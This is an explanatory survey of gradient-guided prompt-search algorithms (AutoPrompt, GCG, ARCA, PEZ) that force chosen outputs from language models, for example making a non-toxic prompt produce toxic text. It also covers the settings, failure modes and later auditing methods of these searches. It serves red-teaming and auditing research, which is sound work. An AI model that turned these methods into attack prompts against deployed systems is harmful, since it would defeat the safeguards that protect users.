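To search for a target string with AutoPrompt, start with any prompt of the chosen length and repeat these steps:

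1. Pick one position in the prompt.
2. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at that position.
3. Shortlist the *k* tokens that the gradient ranks highest.
4. Run the model once with each of these *k* tokens in place.
5. Keep the token that gives the lowest target loss.

### What AutoPrompt was for

In 2020, Shin and colleagues instead wanted to find out which facts were stored in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in text. For each kind of fact, they searched for a few tokens that would work with every example. The prompt for a musician's genre, for instance, consisted of the musician's name, the found tokens and a blank. For Hall Overton, it was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto", followed by the blank.

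The same tokens had to work for up to 1,000 training facts. In each iteration, the search used one batch of facts to shortlist tokens and another to compare those tokens. It then checked the prompt on withheld facts, and at the end it returned the prompt that had done best on them. The search also excluded proper nouns and any answer from the training facts, because a prompt that contained common answers could have scored well by revealing them.

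Shin and colleagues tested the prompts on LAMA, a benchmark with 41 kinds of fact. BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, 34.1% with the best earlier method that used one prompt per kind of fact, and 31.1% with handwritten prompts. Compared with the handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt's raised accuracy on musical genres from under 1% to 55%, but lowered it from 74% to 40% on naming the country or region that a city is the capital of. Shin and colleagues called the greedy search "sometimes brittle".

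### From many examples to one string

The search is simpler with one fixed target string because there is only one example. The gradient and the test results no longer depend on which facts are in the batch, and no held-out data is needed because we can check directly whether the model outputs the string. The prompt can also include tokens that suit only this target. For example, "Florida" helps to force "Rick Scott" but would be useless in a prompt meant to work for every senator.

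A longer target also makes the search harder. BERT had to predict only one word per example, but a target string has several tokens. Each replacement in the prompt affects the probability of all of them. A new prompt token might make "Rick" more likely but make "Scott" less likely to follow "Rick". The gradient adds up these effects, so the shortlist favours tokens that seem to help overall. The algorithm hardly changes. Shin and colleagues note that for models that generate text from left to right, the only adjustment is to put the predicted token at the end.

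In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 texts from one prompt, then used GCG to search for another prompt that made all 100 likely. They minimized the sum of the losses on the 100 texts, so the new prompt had to imitate the original's general effect rather than force one exact output.

### The GCG procedure

GCG also starts with a prompt of fixed length. It repeats these steps:

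1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradients at every position.
2. Shortlist the *k* highest-ranked tokens at each position.
3. Make *B* candidate prompts. For each one, pick a position at random, pick a token at random from that position's shortlist, and make that single replacement.
4. Run the model on all *B* candidates.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest target loss as the new prompt.

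*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used GCG to force ordinary sentences from Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open chat models from 2023. The targets included news headlines, the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and the first lines of corporate emails. One target was "Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward."

To see how the algorithms differ, suppose the target is "Rick Scott" and the current prompt, "old Kansas map office governor", has a loss of 9.0 nats. Each algorithm shortlists four tokens per position and can test four candidates. AutoPrompt has picked the third position. The losses are invented.

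| Algorithm | Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | "map" → "state" | 8.8 |
| AutoPrompt | "map" → "former" | 8.6 |
| AutoPrompt | "map" → "county" | 9.1 |
| AutoPrompt | "map" → "page" | 9.3 |
| GCG | "old" → "current" | 8.9 |
| GCG | "Kansas" → "Florida" | 6.2 |
| GCG | "map" → "county" | 9.1 |
| GCG | "governor" → "senator" | 8.7 |

AutoPrompt continues with the prompt "old Kansas former office governor", and GCG with "old Florida map office governor". Each method made four test runs, but GCG reduced the loss seven times as much as AutoPrompt did.

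GCG was lucky to test "Florida" here, since the chance that its four tests would include that word, out of 20 possible replacements, was only 19%. If AutoPrompt picks positions at random, it has a 20% chance of picking the second one, where it would have tested "Florida" for certain. Not fixing the position in advance therefore gives no advantage in finding one particular replacement.

### Why leaving the position open helps

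GCG has an advantage when several replacements would lower the loss. AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per iteration, so an iteration makes no progress if no replacement at that position lowers the loss. GCG spreads its tests across positions, so some of them will probably be at a position where a replacement helps.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and both algorithms shortlist 256 tokens per position and make 256 tests per iteration. At four positions, 5% of the shortlisted tokens lower the loss, and at the other 16, none do. AutoPrompt picks one of those four positions in 20% of iterations and gains nothing in the rest. Each GCG test has a 1% chance of finding an improvement, so 256 tests find at least one 92% of the time.

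AutoPrompt does better when it picks a useful position, because it tests the whole shortlist there. GCG tests only about 13 tokens per position in this example and can easily miss the best one. But GCG finds a fairly good replacement in nearly every iteration, which usually helps more than finding the best one in every fifth iteration, as AutoPrompt does. GCG's advantage is probably small early in a search, when almost any position can be improved, and larger near the end.

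Maloyan and colleagues describe leaving the position open as a seemingly minor change that substantially improves performance at the same computational complexity. Cherepanova and Zou's results are consistent with this, since GCG succeeded more than twice as often as AutoPrompt on the same Wikipedia sentences and the same Llama 2 model. But they don't give their AutoPrompt settings, so the choice of position may not explain the whole gap.

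GCG still chooses positions at random, so it runs as many tests at unpromising positions as at promising ones. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a similar search, used to make texts harder to translate, that ranks every combination of position and token in a single list and keeps the top 200, so positions with larger gradients get more tests. But if the gradient badly overestimates the effects at one position, that position can fill much of the list.

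### Choosing the settings

GCG users must choose *k*, *B*, the number of iterations and a starting prompt. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, used fewer iterations than Cherepanova and Zou but more candidates per iteration. Skapars and colleagues, who ran GCG as a baseline for reconstructing prompts, tested far more candidates in total.

| | Shortlist per position (*k*) | Candidates per iteration (*B*) | Maximum iterations | Candidates in a full run |
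|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherepanova and Zou | 256 | 256 | 1,000 | 256,000 |
| Skapars and colleagues | 128 | 700 | 700 | 490,000 |
| Akar | 256 | 512 | 250 | 128,000 |

The shortlist size *k* controls how much the search relies on the gradient. If *k* is small, the search tests only tokens near the top of the ranking. If *k* is as large as the vocabulary, the gradient has no effect and the search is random. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried random search to check whether their memorization results depended on how informative the gradient was for each text. It gave similar trends on the model Pythia-1.4B.

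*B* controls how thoroughly the search tests replacements before choosing one. With 20 positions and 256 tokens on each shortlist, there are 5,120 possible replacements. The search tests at most 5% of them per iteration with Cherepanova and Zou's settings, and at most 10% with Akar's. A larger *B* tends to find a better replacement but allows fewer iterations for the same number of model runs.

The simplest starting prompts are meaningless. Cherepanova and Zou begin with 20 exclamation marks, Akar with a row of x's, and Schwarzschild and colleagues with random tokens. A better start can help a lot. Melamed and colleagues ran GCG from arbitrary tokens and from prompts that GPT-4 had guessed from the 100 texts, and judged each result by how closely the model's outputs matched those from the original prompt. Over 100 original prompts, GCG did better from GPT-4's guess about 90% of the time,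 and it improved on the guess itself in about 92% of cases.

A prompt found for one target can also be a good starting point in the search for another. Maloyan and colleagues report that one team in the 2023 trojan detection contest sped up its searches by reusing prompts like this, even when the two targets and their prompts had nothing obvious in common. The team added each successful prompt it found to pools for later searches. This method may not work as well on models without planted triggers.

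GCG makes random choices, so two runs with the same settings can end differently, and restarting easily raises the odds of success. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success. Schwarzschild and colleagues build restarts into their search for the shortest prompt that produces a given text. They begin with five random tokens and up to 200 iterations. After a success they start again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more. Each time the prompt gets longer, they allow 20% more iterations, because longer prompts usually took more steps to converge.

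### Different versions of GCG

Published descriptions of GCG don't always match. The steps above follow Schwarzschild and colleagues' pseudocode, which draws both the position and the token at random for every candidate. Melamed and colleagues describe drawing one random token for each position, which would give only 20 candidates for a 20-token prompt. Cardoso and colleagues write that the search selects a random position and then samples replacements. If that means one position for the whole batch, the result is much closer to AutoPrompt. These may be loose descriptions of the same code, but implementing them literally would produce different searches.

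Versions also differ in whether they can accept a worse prompt. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' pseudocode, the best candidate always replaces the current prompt, even if its loss is higher. Skapars and colleagues accept a replacement only if it lowers the loss. Their pseudocode also goes through the candidates one by one and keeps each change that gives a lower loss than at the start of the iteration, so a single iteration can change several tokens.

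*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a stricter rule in a related search for pairs of tokens with a chosen similarity inside the model. Picking the tokens with the most negative gradients didn't reliably lower the loss, possibly because the changes were too large. The researchers therefore limited the search to tokens with smaller predicted effects, rejected any step that didn't lower the loss enough, and then tightened the limit. They also kept the best pair found so far.

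Keeping the best result matters for GCG too, because the search can accept worse prompts and may not end on its best one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which looks for prompts that reproduce a given image, runs GCG for 3,000 steps and returns the best prompt from the run. A search for an exact string can instead stop at the first match, as Schwarzschild and colleagues do.

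Akar kept the same search but changed the loss. The aim was to make small models answer English questions in German by adding 20 tokens after the question. One version minimized the ordinary target loss for the string "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). The other used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. It searched for tokens that would produce nearly the same activations without the vector.

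On 30 questions, the target string led Gemma-2-2B to answer in German 37% of the time, compared with 87% for the activation loss. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 83% and 97%. These percentages measure how often the model answered in German, not how often it wrote the target string. Akar tried only one German string, and another might have worked better.

### How a search gets stuck

A coordinate search can reach a local minimum, which is a prompt that no single token replacement improves even though a better prompt of the same length exists. This can happen when two tokens help only when they appear together. Suppose the target is "Joe Manchin", who was a senator for West Virginia in 2022, and the prompt contains "New York senator". The table gives invented losses for four versions of the state's name.

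| | "York" | "Virginia" |
|---|---|---|
| "New" | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| "West" | 8.3 | 1.2 |

Changing either word alone makes the prompt worse, but changing both lowers the loss by 6.8 nats. A search that changes one word at a time and accepts only improvements will never get from "New York" to "West Virginia" by changing these two words.

Testing pairs of replacements would solve this problem, but there are too many pairs to test. With 20 positions and 256 shortlisted tokens at each, there are 5,120 single replacements and about 12.5 million pairs. The gradient helps little in choosing between pairs, because its estimates don't account for how two replacements interact.

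It's also hard to tell whether a search has reached a local minimum. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, checking every single-token replacement would take about a million model runs. If the loss has stopped falling, a useful token may be missing from the shortlists, or the search may not have drawn it yet. More iterations can help in the second case, but not if the prompt is at a local minimum and the search accepts only improvements.

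The search can escape a local minimum by accepting a worse prompt. If "New Virginia" is the best candidate in a batch, standard GCG will move to it even though the loss rises from 8.0 to 8.1. Replacing "New" with "West" then makes the loss much lower. But the search may test "York" again before "West" and return to "New York". *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* prevents such reversals by freezing any position that the search changed in either of the last two iterations. It also keeps 50 versions of the text at once, including some random ones that are not among the best, so they don't all end up at the same local minimum.

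Standard GCG swaps one token at a time. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out that, because GCG only swaps tokens, the result always has as many tokens as the starting prompt. If that length is wrong, the only option is to start again with a prompt of a different length. Melamed and colleagues, whose GCG runs sometimes failed to find a good prompt, suggest algorithms that can edit several tokens at once and insert or delete tokens.

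Akar tried a less drastic restart. In these runs, one set of 20 tokens had to make a model answer many different questions in German, and the activation loss changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. At step 125, Akar had another language model rewrite the tokens as readable text, then continued the search from that text. Without the rewrite, Gemma-2-2B answered 73% of 30 new questions in German. The share was 97% with a rewrite by GPT-5.5 and 83% with one by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

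Akar suggests that the rewrite helped the search explore new prompts. But the final loss was about the same with and without it, so the search probably didn't reach a much better minimum. A more likely explanation is that readable text works better on questions the search never used. This benefit would be less useful for forcing one fixed string, where the prompt has to work only once.

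## ARCA: optimizing the prompt and the output together

Jones and colleagues designed ARCA to choose the output during the search for a prompt. AutoPrompt and GCG need a target string, but an auditor often knows only what kind of output to look for. For example, an auditor might worry that a model will switch to English when it should continue in French. Any English output would count, but a separate search for every possible phrase would take far too long, and many phrases may have no French prompt that produces them.

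### The auditing problem

The auditor first writes down a score φ(*x*, *o*), the auditing objective, which rates a prompt *x* and an output *o* together. The task is then to

maximize φ(*x*, *o*) over all prompts *x* and outputs *o*, subject to *f*(*x*) = *o*,

where *f*(*x*) is still the model's greedy output. For language switching, φ is French(*x*) + English(*o*), and each term is high when the text looks like that language. If φ is 1 for one particular output and 0 for all others, the problem is forcing again.

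The problem is hard because the model must continue the French phrase with the English one. Without this constraint it would be trivial, since anyone can write down a French phrase and an English one.

A search over prompts alone could run the model on each prompt and score the result with φ(*x*, *f*(*x*)), but the greedy output changes in jumps, so the English score usually doesn't guide the search. Making the output a separate variable lets the search put an English word into it directly and then look for a prompt that makes the word likely. Jones and colleagues argue that this matters most for rare behaviours, because few prompts give any signal about them.

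Since *f*(*x*) = *o* can't be differentiated, they replace the constraint with a second term:

maximize φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*).

The log-probability is the target loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better, but *o* can now change too. During the search, *o* is only a proposal, and the model would usually write something else after *x*. The weight λ controls how much the log-probability counts relative to φ. If λ is too small, the search can settle on perfect English that the model would never produce after *x*. If it is too large, the search can settle on a likely output without the right property, such as more French. A run therefore counts as a success only if the greedy output equals *o* and φ is above a threshold.

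### Why an ordinary gradient fails on output tokens

ARCA is a coordinate search, like AutoPrompt and GCG, but it changes tokens in the output as well as the prompt. The usual gradient estimate works for prompt tokens but leaves out part of the effect of changing an output token.

Take the output "in the city". Its log-probability is

log *p*("in" | *x*) + log *p*("the" | *x*, "in") + log *p*("city" | *x*, "in", "the").

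Suppose we replace "the" with another token *v*. The term for "in" stays the same. The term for "city" changes because the model reads *v* before predicting "city", and the gradient captures this effect through *v*'s embedding. The middle term also changes, because *v* determines which second-token probability to look up. But the model computes those probabilities before it reads *v*, so moving *v*'s embedding slightly changes neither the probabilities nor the lookup, and this term contributes nothing to the gradient.

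The gradient would therefore give high scores to tokens that make "city" likely, whether or not they are likely to follow "in". For example, "inner" might rank very high, although "in inner city" is an improbable phrase. Nothing follows the last output token, so the gradient of the log-probability at that position is exactly zero.

### Splitting the objective

Jones and colleagues fix this by computing the missing part exactly. Suppose the search puts token *v* at output position *i*. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of the new output is

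log *p*(*o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *v* | *x*) + log *p*(*o*ᵢ₊₁, …, *o*ₙ | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *v*).

One forward pass gives the first part for every *v* at once, because a language model always outputs probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The second part would need a separate run for each *v*, so ARCA estimates it with gradients. The full score of a candidate is *A*(*v*) + *S*(*v*), where

*A*(*v*) = λ log *p*(*o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *v* | *x*) is exact, and

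*S*(*v*) = φ(*x*, *o* with *v* at position *i*) + λ log *p*(*o*ᵢ₊₁, …, *o*ₙ | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *v*) is estimated.

The auditing objective φ is in the estimated part because it could be any differentiable function. In the joint experiments, φ was a sum of single-token scores, which the team could compute in advance for the whole vocabulary. With such a sum, ranking candidates for the last output token requires no estimate.

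The whole output comes after the prompt, so the split has no exact part for a prompt token. When the target is fixed, the split therefore makes no difference, and ARCA differs from AutoPrompt only in where it takes its gradients.

### Averaging gradients at random tokens

AutoPrompt takes one gradient, at the token currently in the prompt. ARCA instead tries *k* random vocabulary tokens in that position and averages their gradients. If *g*ⱼ is the gradient of *S* with the *j*th random token in place, and *e*ᵥ is the embedding of *v*, averaging the *k* first-order approximations gives

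*S*(*v*) ≈ *e*ᵥ · (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ)/*k* + a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

As in AutoPrompt, one multiplication by the embedding matrix scores the whole vocabulary. The *k* versions of the text differ in only one token, so a single backward pass can process them as a batch.

The averaging is meant to handle long jumps between embeddings. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the score mostly rises with that number but falls near the current token, where its slope is −0.5. At four random tokens, the slopes are 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and 1.5. The gradient at the current token would rank the tokens with the smallest numbers first, which is wrong over most of the range. The average of the four slopes is 1.0, which ranks the tokens with the largest numbers first.

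Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and a better fit to the vocabulary as a whole. It probably makes the estimate less accurate near the current token. GlitchMiner, which searches for glitch tokens, deals with the same problem by considering only near neighbours instead. Averaging also can't help when the best tokens lie in the middle of the range, because a linear score always ranks the tokens at one end highest.

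### The algorithm

ARCA stands for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. The search starts with a random prompt and a random output of chosen lengths, then repeats these steps:

1. Move to the next position, going through the prompt from start to end and then the output.
2. Put *k* random tokens in that position, one at a time, and average the gradients of *S*.
3. Score the whole vocabulary with the averaged gradient. At an output position, add the exact term *A*.
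4. Shortlist the tokens with the highest scores and compute the true objective for each.
5. Keep the token with the highest true objective.
6. Stop if the greedy output equals *o* and φ is above the threshold.

Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens, a shortlist of 32, and at most 50 passes through all the positions. In their pseudocode, the best shortlisted token always replaces the current one, so a step can lower the objective. Step 3 of the pseudocode also adds the plain probability of *v*, omitting the logarithm and λ used in the derivation. Plain probabilities differ by at most 1, while log-probabilities can differ by 10 or more, so implementing the pseudocode literally would give the exact term much less influence.

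### Tracing a two-token output

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prompt is "trop lieu", the proposed output is "piano table", and λ is 1. The search has reached the first output position. The prompt's French score is the same for every candidate, so it can be ignored.

| Candidate for "piano" | English score | Log-probability after the prompt (exact) | Log-probability of "table" next (estimated) | Total |
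|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | −0.1 | −1.2 | −8.0 | −9.3 |
| "the" | −0.1 | −2.3 | −7.5 | −9.9 |
| "de" | −3.0 | −0.9 | −8.5 | −12.4 |
| "coffee" | −0.1 | −11.0 | −1.5 | −12.6 |

An ordinary gradient would leave out the exact column and rank "coffee" first, because it goes so well with "table". With the exact term, "coffee" ranks last, since GPT-2 would hardly ever write it after "trop lieu". If the test runs confirm that "of" is best, the output becomes "of table".

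Nothing follows the second output position, so every number there is exact.

| Candidate for "table" | English score | Log-probability after "trop lieu of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| "a" | −0.2 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| "la" | −3.5 | −1.6 | −5.1 |

The search picks "the". An ordinary gradient would rank tokens here using only the English score, and thousands of tokens score well. If 10,000 tokens were tied, a random shortlist of 32 would include "the" only 0.3% of the time.

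The output is now "of the", but the search continues because greedy decoding after "trop lieu" would start with "de", which has a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for "of". The search returns to the prompt and tries other French tokens in place of "trop". Suppose "latitude" raises the probability of "of" to 0.45 and lowers that of "de" to 0.20, while "the" stays the most likely token after "of". Greedy decoding then produces "of the", and the search stops. These steps are invented, but Jones and colleagues list "latitude lieu" followed by "of the" among their pairs for GPT-2.

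### The joint experiments

Jones and colleagues tested joint search on two tasks in 2023, using the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. One task was to find a non-toxic prompt that produces a toxic output, and the other was to find a French or German prompt that produces an English output. Their AutoPrompt baseline also searched over the prompt and the output, but it estimated the whole objective from a single gradient at the current token.

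| | Non-toxic to toxic | French or German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 and GPT-J | GPT-2 |
| Source of the token scores | BERT-based toxicity classifier | FastText language identifier |
| Condition on the prompt | every token less than 1% likely to be toxic | average score for the language above 0.5 |
| Condition on the output | at least one token more than 50% likely to be toxic | average English score above 0.5 |
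| Prompt length | same as the output, or one token longer or shorter | same as the output |
| Random restarts | 200 | 200 |
| ARCA | found solutions at all lengths | found solutions at all lengths, but less often |
| AutoPrompt | found none | found none |

AutoPrompt had no successes in 200 restarts, so its true success rate is probably below 1.5%. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to the exact term. The comparison alone doesn't prove this, because ARCA also averages its gradients. But when the target is fixed, averaging is the only difference between the methods, and AutoPrompt still succeeds fairly often, so the lack of averaging is unlikely to explain a drop to zero. Adding only the exact term to AutoPrompt would be a cleaner test.

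The team suggests that ARCA did worse on language switching because completions that change language are harder to find. The different success conditions may also have contributed. A toxic output needs only one token above the threshold, which gets easier as the output gets longer, while an English output has to score well on average. The two success rates therefore don't show how common the two behaviours are.

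The team also recorded how often the greedy output matched *o*, whether or not the pair had the right property. A run that passes only this check has found something the model does, but not the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

### When the search exploits the score

Jones and colleagues found that when a neural classifier scored the whole output for toxicity, the search returned text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. A classifier learns from ordinary text, so its scores for strange strings of tokens can be badly wrong. A search that tests thousands of strings and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to find those mistakes.

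The team therefore ran the classifier on single tokens and added the logarithms of the results. A token's score doesn't depend on its neighbours, so there are no odd combinations to exploit. The scores also take little computation, since one table covers the whole vocabulary.

The disadvantage is that the score ignores meaning that comes from combining words. The team's list of toxic completions includes "Did you hear that quantum predicted miniature", which GPT-2 completes with "black hole". At least one of those two words presumably scored as toxic by itself, although the phrase is harmless. The score can also miss a prompt that is offensive as a whole but made of harmless words.

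The language results have a similar problem. These are some of the pairs that ARCA found on GPT-2:

| Language of the prompt, by token score | Prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| French | "lieu chef tenant axe" | "to the head" |
| French | "estchef tenant" | "in the city" |
| French | "trop" | "ical cycl" |
| German | "von dem tore Derich" | "from the ground and" |
| German | "Ort albeit hat" | "he was" |
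| German | "Der" | "ived from" |

All four words of "lieu chef tenant axe" are also English words, so it's not surprising that GPT-2 continues in English. "Trop" is French for "too much", but GPT-2 treats it as the start of "tropical", probably in "tropical cyclone". "Der" is a German article, but GPT-2 extends it to "Derived from". "Von dem" is more clearly German, but "tore" is an English verb as well as the German word for gates or goals, and "from the ground" fits the English verb.

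A joint search tends to find the easiest pair that scores well. Here, the prompts often consist of tokens that the language identifier labels as French but GPT-2 can easily process as English. The outputs are also repetitive, and dozens of the listed French prompts lead to "of the". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are ungrammatical or lack spaces, but they still count the pairs as abrupt changes of language, though many are weak evidence of such changes. The comparison with AutoPrompt is more reliable, since both algorithms used the same scores and AutoPrompt didn't find even these easy pairs.

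An auditor could use the token scores to guide the search, then have a person or a separate classifier check the results afterwards. Because the search never optimizes against this check, it is less likely to exploit the check's mistakes. If the auditor ran thousands of searches and kept only the prompt-output pairs that passed, some of those pairs would still have passed by mistake.

### Later searches over prompts and outputs

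More recent methods usually have a language model write whole prompts or outputs instead of replacing tokens one at a time. This lets them handle longer and more natural text than ARCA, whose prompts and outputs were only a few tokens long.

Li and colleagues search for the output first and the prompt second. The auditor describes the desired property as a question and answer about the response. For example, the response might have to support the false belief that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. One trained model writes a response that fits the description, and another writes a prompt meant to produce it. The target model then responds to the prompt, and a judge model scores its output, which doesn't have to match the planned response exactly.

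An early experiment compared this with training a model to write prompts directly from the description. The score was the average log-probability the judge gave to the wanted answer.

| Method | Average score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.13 | 32% |
| Trained on prompts alone | −1.13 | 32% |
| Response first, then prompt | −0.70 | 50% |
| Original prompts | −0.77 | 46% |

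Training on prompts alone gave no improvement, while choosing a response first did slightly better than the prompts from which the team had derived the descriptions. This result supports Jones and colleagues' argument for treating the output as a separate variable, although it comes from a very different algorithm. The team dropped the prompt-only approach early, so it might have done better with more tuning.

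The full method was tested on 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, as both target and judge. It succeeded on 85% of them with 25 attempts per misconception. But Li and colleagues saw their searches exploit judge models, and one of their examples is doubtful. To get the model to support the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the search produced a first-person story about being bitten. The model continued the story and described the transformation. This satisfies the description, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is misinformed about vampires.

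For very rare behaviours, even a good judge does little to guide the search, because almost every response scores zero. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, handles this. A separate proposal model writes the responses, and the search uses them to calculate a lower bound, called the propensity bound, as a smoother reward. According to Transluce's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound covers how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a plain-language description.

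A simple version shows why one proposed response is enough for a lower bound. Let *r*(*y*) be a score between 0 and 1 for each response *y*. If the model samples its responses at random, its average score on prompt *x* is

Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) *r*(*y*), summed over all responses *y*.

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for any single response *o*. Taking logarithms gives

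log(average score) ≥ log *r*(*o*) + log *p*(*o* | *x*).

The right-hand side is ARCA's relaxed objective with λ = 1 and φ = log *r*. For example, if the model writes *o* with probability 0.001 and *o* scores 0.9, the average score is at least 0.0009. Sampling responses would take about 1,000 attempts to produce *o* once, but a search that already has *o* can compute its probability in one forward pass and then look for prompts that raise it.

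In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) also steer both the prompts and the outputs, in conversations of several turns. An auditor model revises its messages after seeing how earlier conversations scored, and the method shifts the target model's sampling towards replies that show the behaviour being tested. It needs the target's next-token probabilities but not its weights or gradients. Skapars and Manino tested four models on eight behaviours, including a harmless one, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. The method scored higher than the ordinary audit in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

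For one behaviour on Qwen3.5-4B, they also measured each side separately with the same computing time. Sampling repeatedly and keeping the best conversation averaged 51% of the maximum score. Revising the messages raised that to 66%, and shifting the replies raised it to 99.5%, so most of the gain came from the output side.

These results reflect the model's normal behaviour less closely than ARCA's do. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 produces the listed output when given one of ARCA's prompts. Sending the model the messages from a BLOOM-WILT conversation will usually produce a different reply from the recorded one, because the search influenced the sampling. To keep the replies realistic, Skapars and Manino exclude tokens that are too improbable under the unmodified model. On average, the model assigned the tokens in the shifted replies a probability of 54%, compared with 51% for the repeated-sampling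 baseline. Ordinary sampling eventually reached the same scores, but only after many more attempts.

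## PEZ: optimizing continuous vectors and rounding them to tokens

PEZ adjusts continuous vectors by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, and gets its prompt by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding (the projection step). It avoids testing replacement tokens, which takes up most of the computation in AutoPrompt, GCG and ARCA.

A soft prompt is made of free vectors, unlike a hard prompt, which is made of real tokens. Soft prompts are much easier to optimize because gradient descent can change every number in them a little at a time. Tarasov and colleagues used a single-vector soft prompt to make a model reproduce long texts. But nobody can type a soft prompt, so a search that optimizes vectors to find a hard prompt must eventually turn them into tokens.

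### Why rounding at the end fails

The obvious approach, training a soft prompt fully and projecting it to tokens once at the end, failed when Akar tried it for making small models answer English questions in German. With 20 free vectors after the question, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 96.7% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 93.3%. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest token, the resulting text produced no German answers.

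Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, also say that rounding a soft prompt loses everything gained by training it. They suggest two reasons. Token embeddings lie far apart in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the nearest token is usually far from the optimized vector. The model is also never trained on vectors between token embeddings, so it may behave erratically on them.

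*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) measured how close one kind of soft prompt comes to real tokens. These soft prompts were vectors that a small network produced from recorded speech for a language model. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. The speech vectors had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 to the nearest token in the vocabulary, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a typical real token and its nearest neighbour.

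The distance a vector moves when rounded is only part of the problem, because a deep network can respond very differently to vectors that round to the same token. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how much a soft prompt's effect can vary while it still rounds to the same text. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with a penalty that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

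On four of the tasks, the rounded prompts shared at least 94% of their words with the chosen text, and accuracy fell by no more than 2% compared with unrestricted soft prompts. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy but rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews but rounded to a line of code. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task worked no better than pulling them towards irrelevant text.

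This weakens the case for the natural fix, which is to penalize vectors for being far from any token. Khashabi and colleagues used such a penalty, and their vectors still did things that the nearby tokens could not. Matching the chosen text also reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest, so larger models seem to allow more of this mismatch between vectors and nearby tokens. With prompts of only four tokens, however, the team struggled to match the chosen text without losing accuracy.

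### The PEZ procedure

Wen and colleagues avoid the space between tokens by computing gradients only at real prompts. PEZ works as follows:

1. Start with one continuous vector per position, copied from a random token's embedding.
2. Project each vector to the nearest token embedding, which gives a real prompt.
3. Run the model forward and backward on this real prompt to get the gradient at every position.
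4. Apply these gradients to the continuous vectors, leaving them unrounded.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then project once more and return the tokens.

If *P* stands for the continuous vectors and γ for the learning rate, which sets the step size, each update is

*P* ← *P* − γ *g*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss at Proj(*P*).

PEZ uses the continuous vectors *P* only to accumulate gradients and choose which tokens to try next. It never feeds them to the model, whereas an ordinary soft-prompt search would compute *g* at *P* itself.

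The idea comes from work on training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Early training methods rounded the weights after every update. Later methods kept a continuous copy of the weights, and Wen and colleagues report that this consistently gave higher accuracy.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the vocabulary has one token at 0 and another at 1, and the prompt is one token long. The losses in this example are invented. The continuous vector starts at 0.1, and a vector at exactly 0.5 rounds to token 0. The slope of the loss at token 0 is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each step moves the vector up by 0.1.

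| Steps taken | Continuous vector | Token in the prompt | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.4 |

For four steps the prompt stays the same, so the gradient is the same each time. On the fifth step the prompt flips to token 1, which has a higher loss. The gradient at token 0 only indicated that moving upwards would lower the loss, and PEZ never checked whether token 1 was better. A coordinate search would have run the model once with token 1 and found that its loss was higher.

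The next steps depend on the slope at token 1. If the slope is +1, the sixth step moves the vector back to 0.5 and the prompt back to token 0. The seventh step returns the prompt to token 1, and the search keeps alternating between the two tokens indefinitely. If the slope is negative, the vector keeps moving up and the prompt stays on the worse token.

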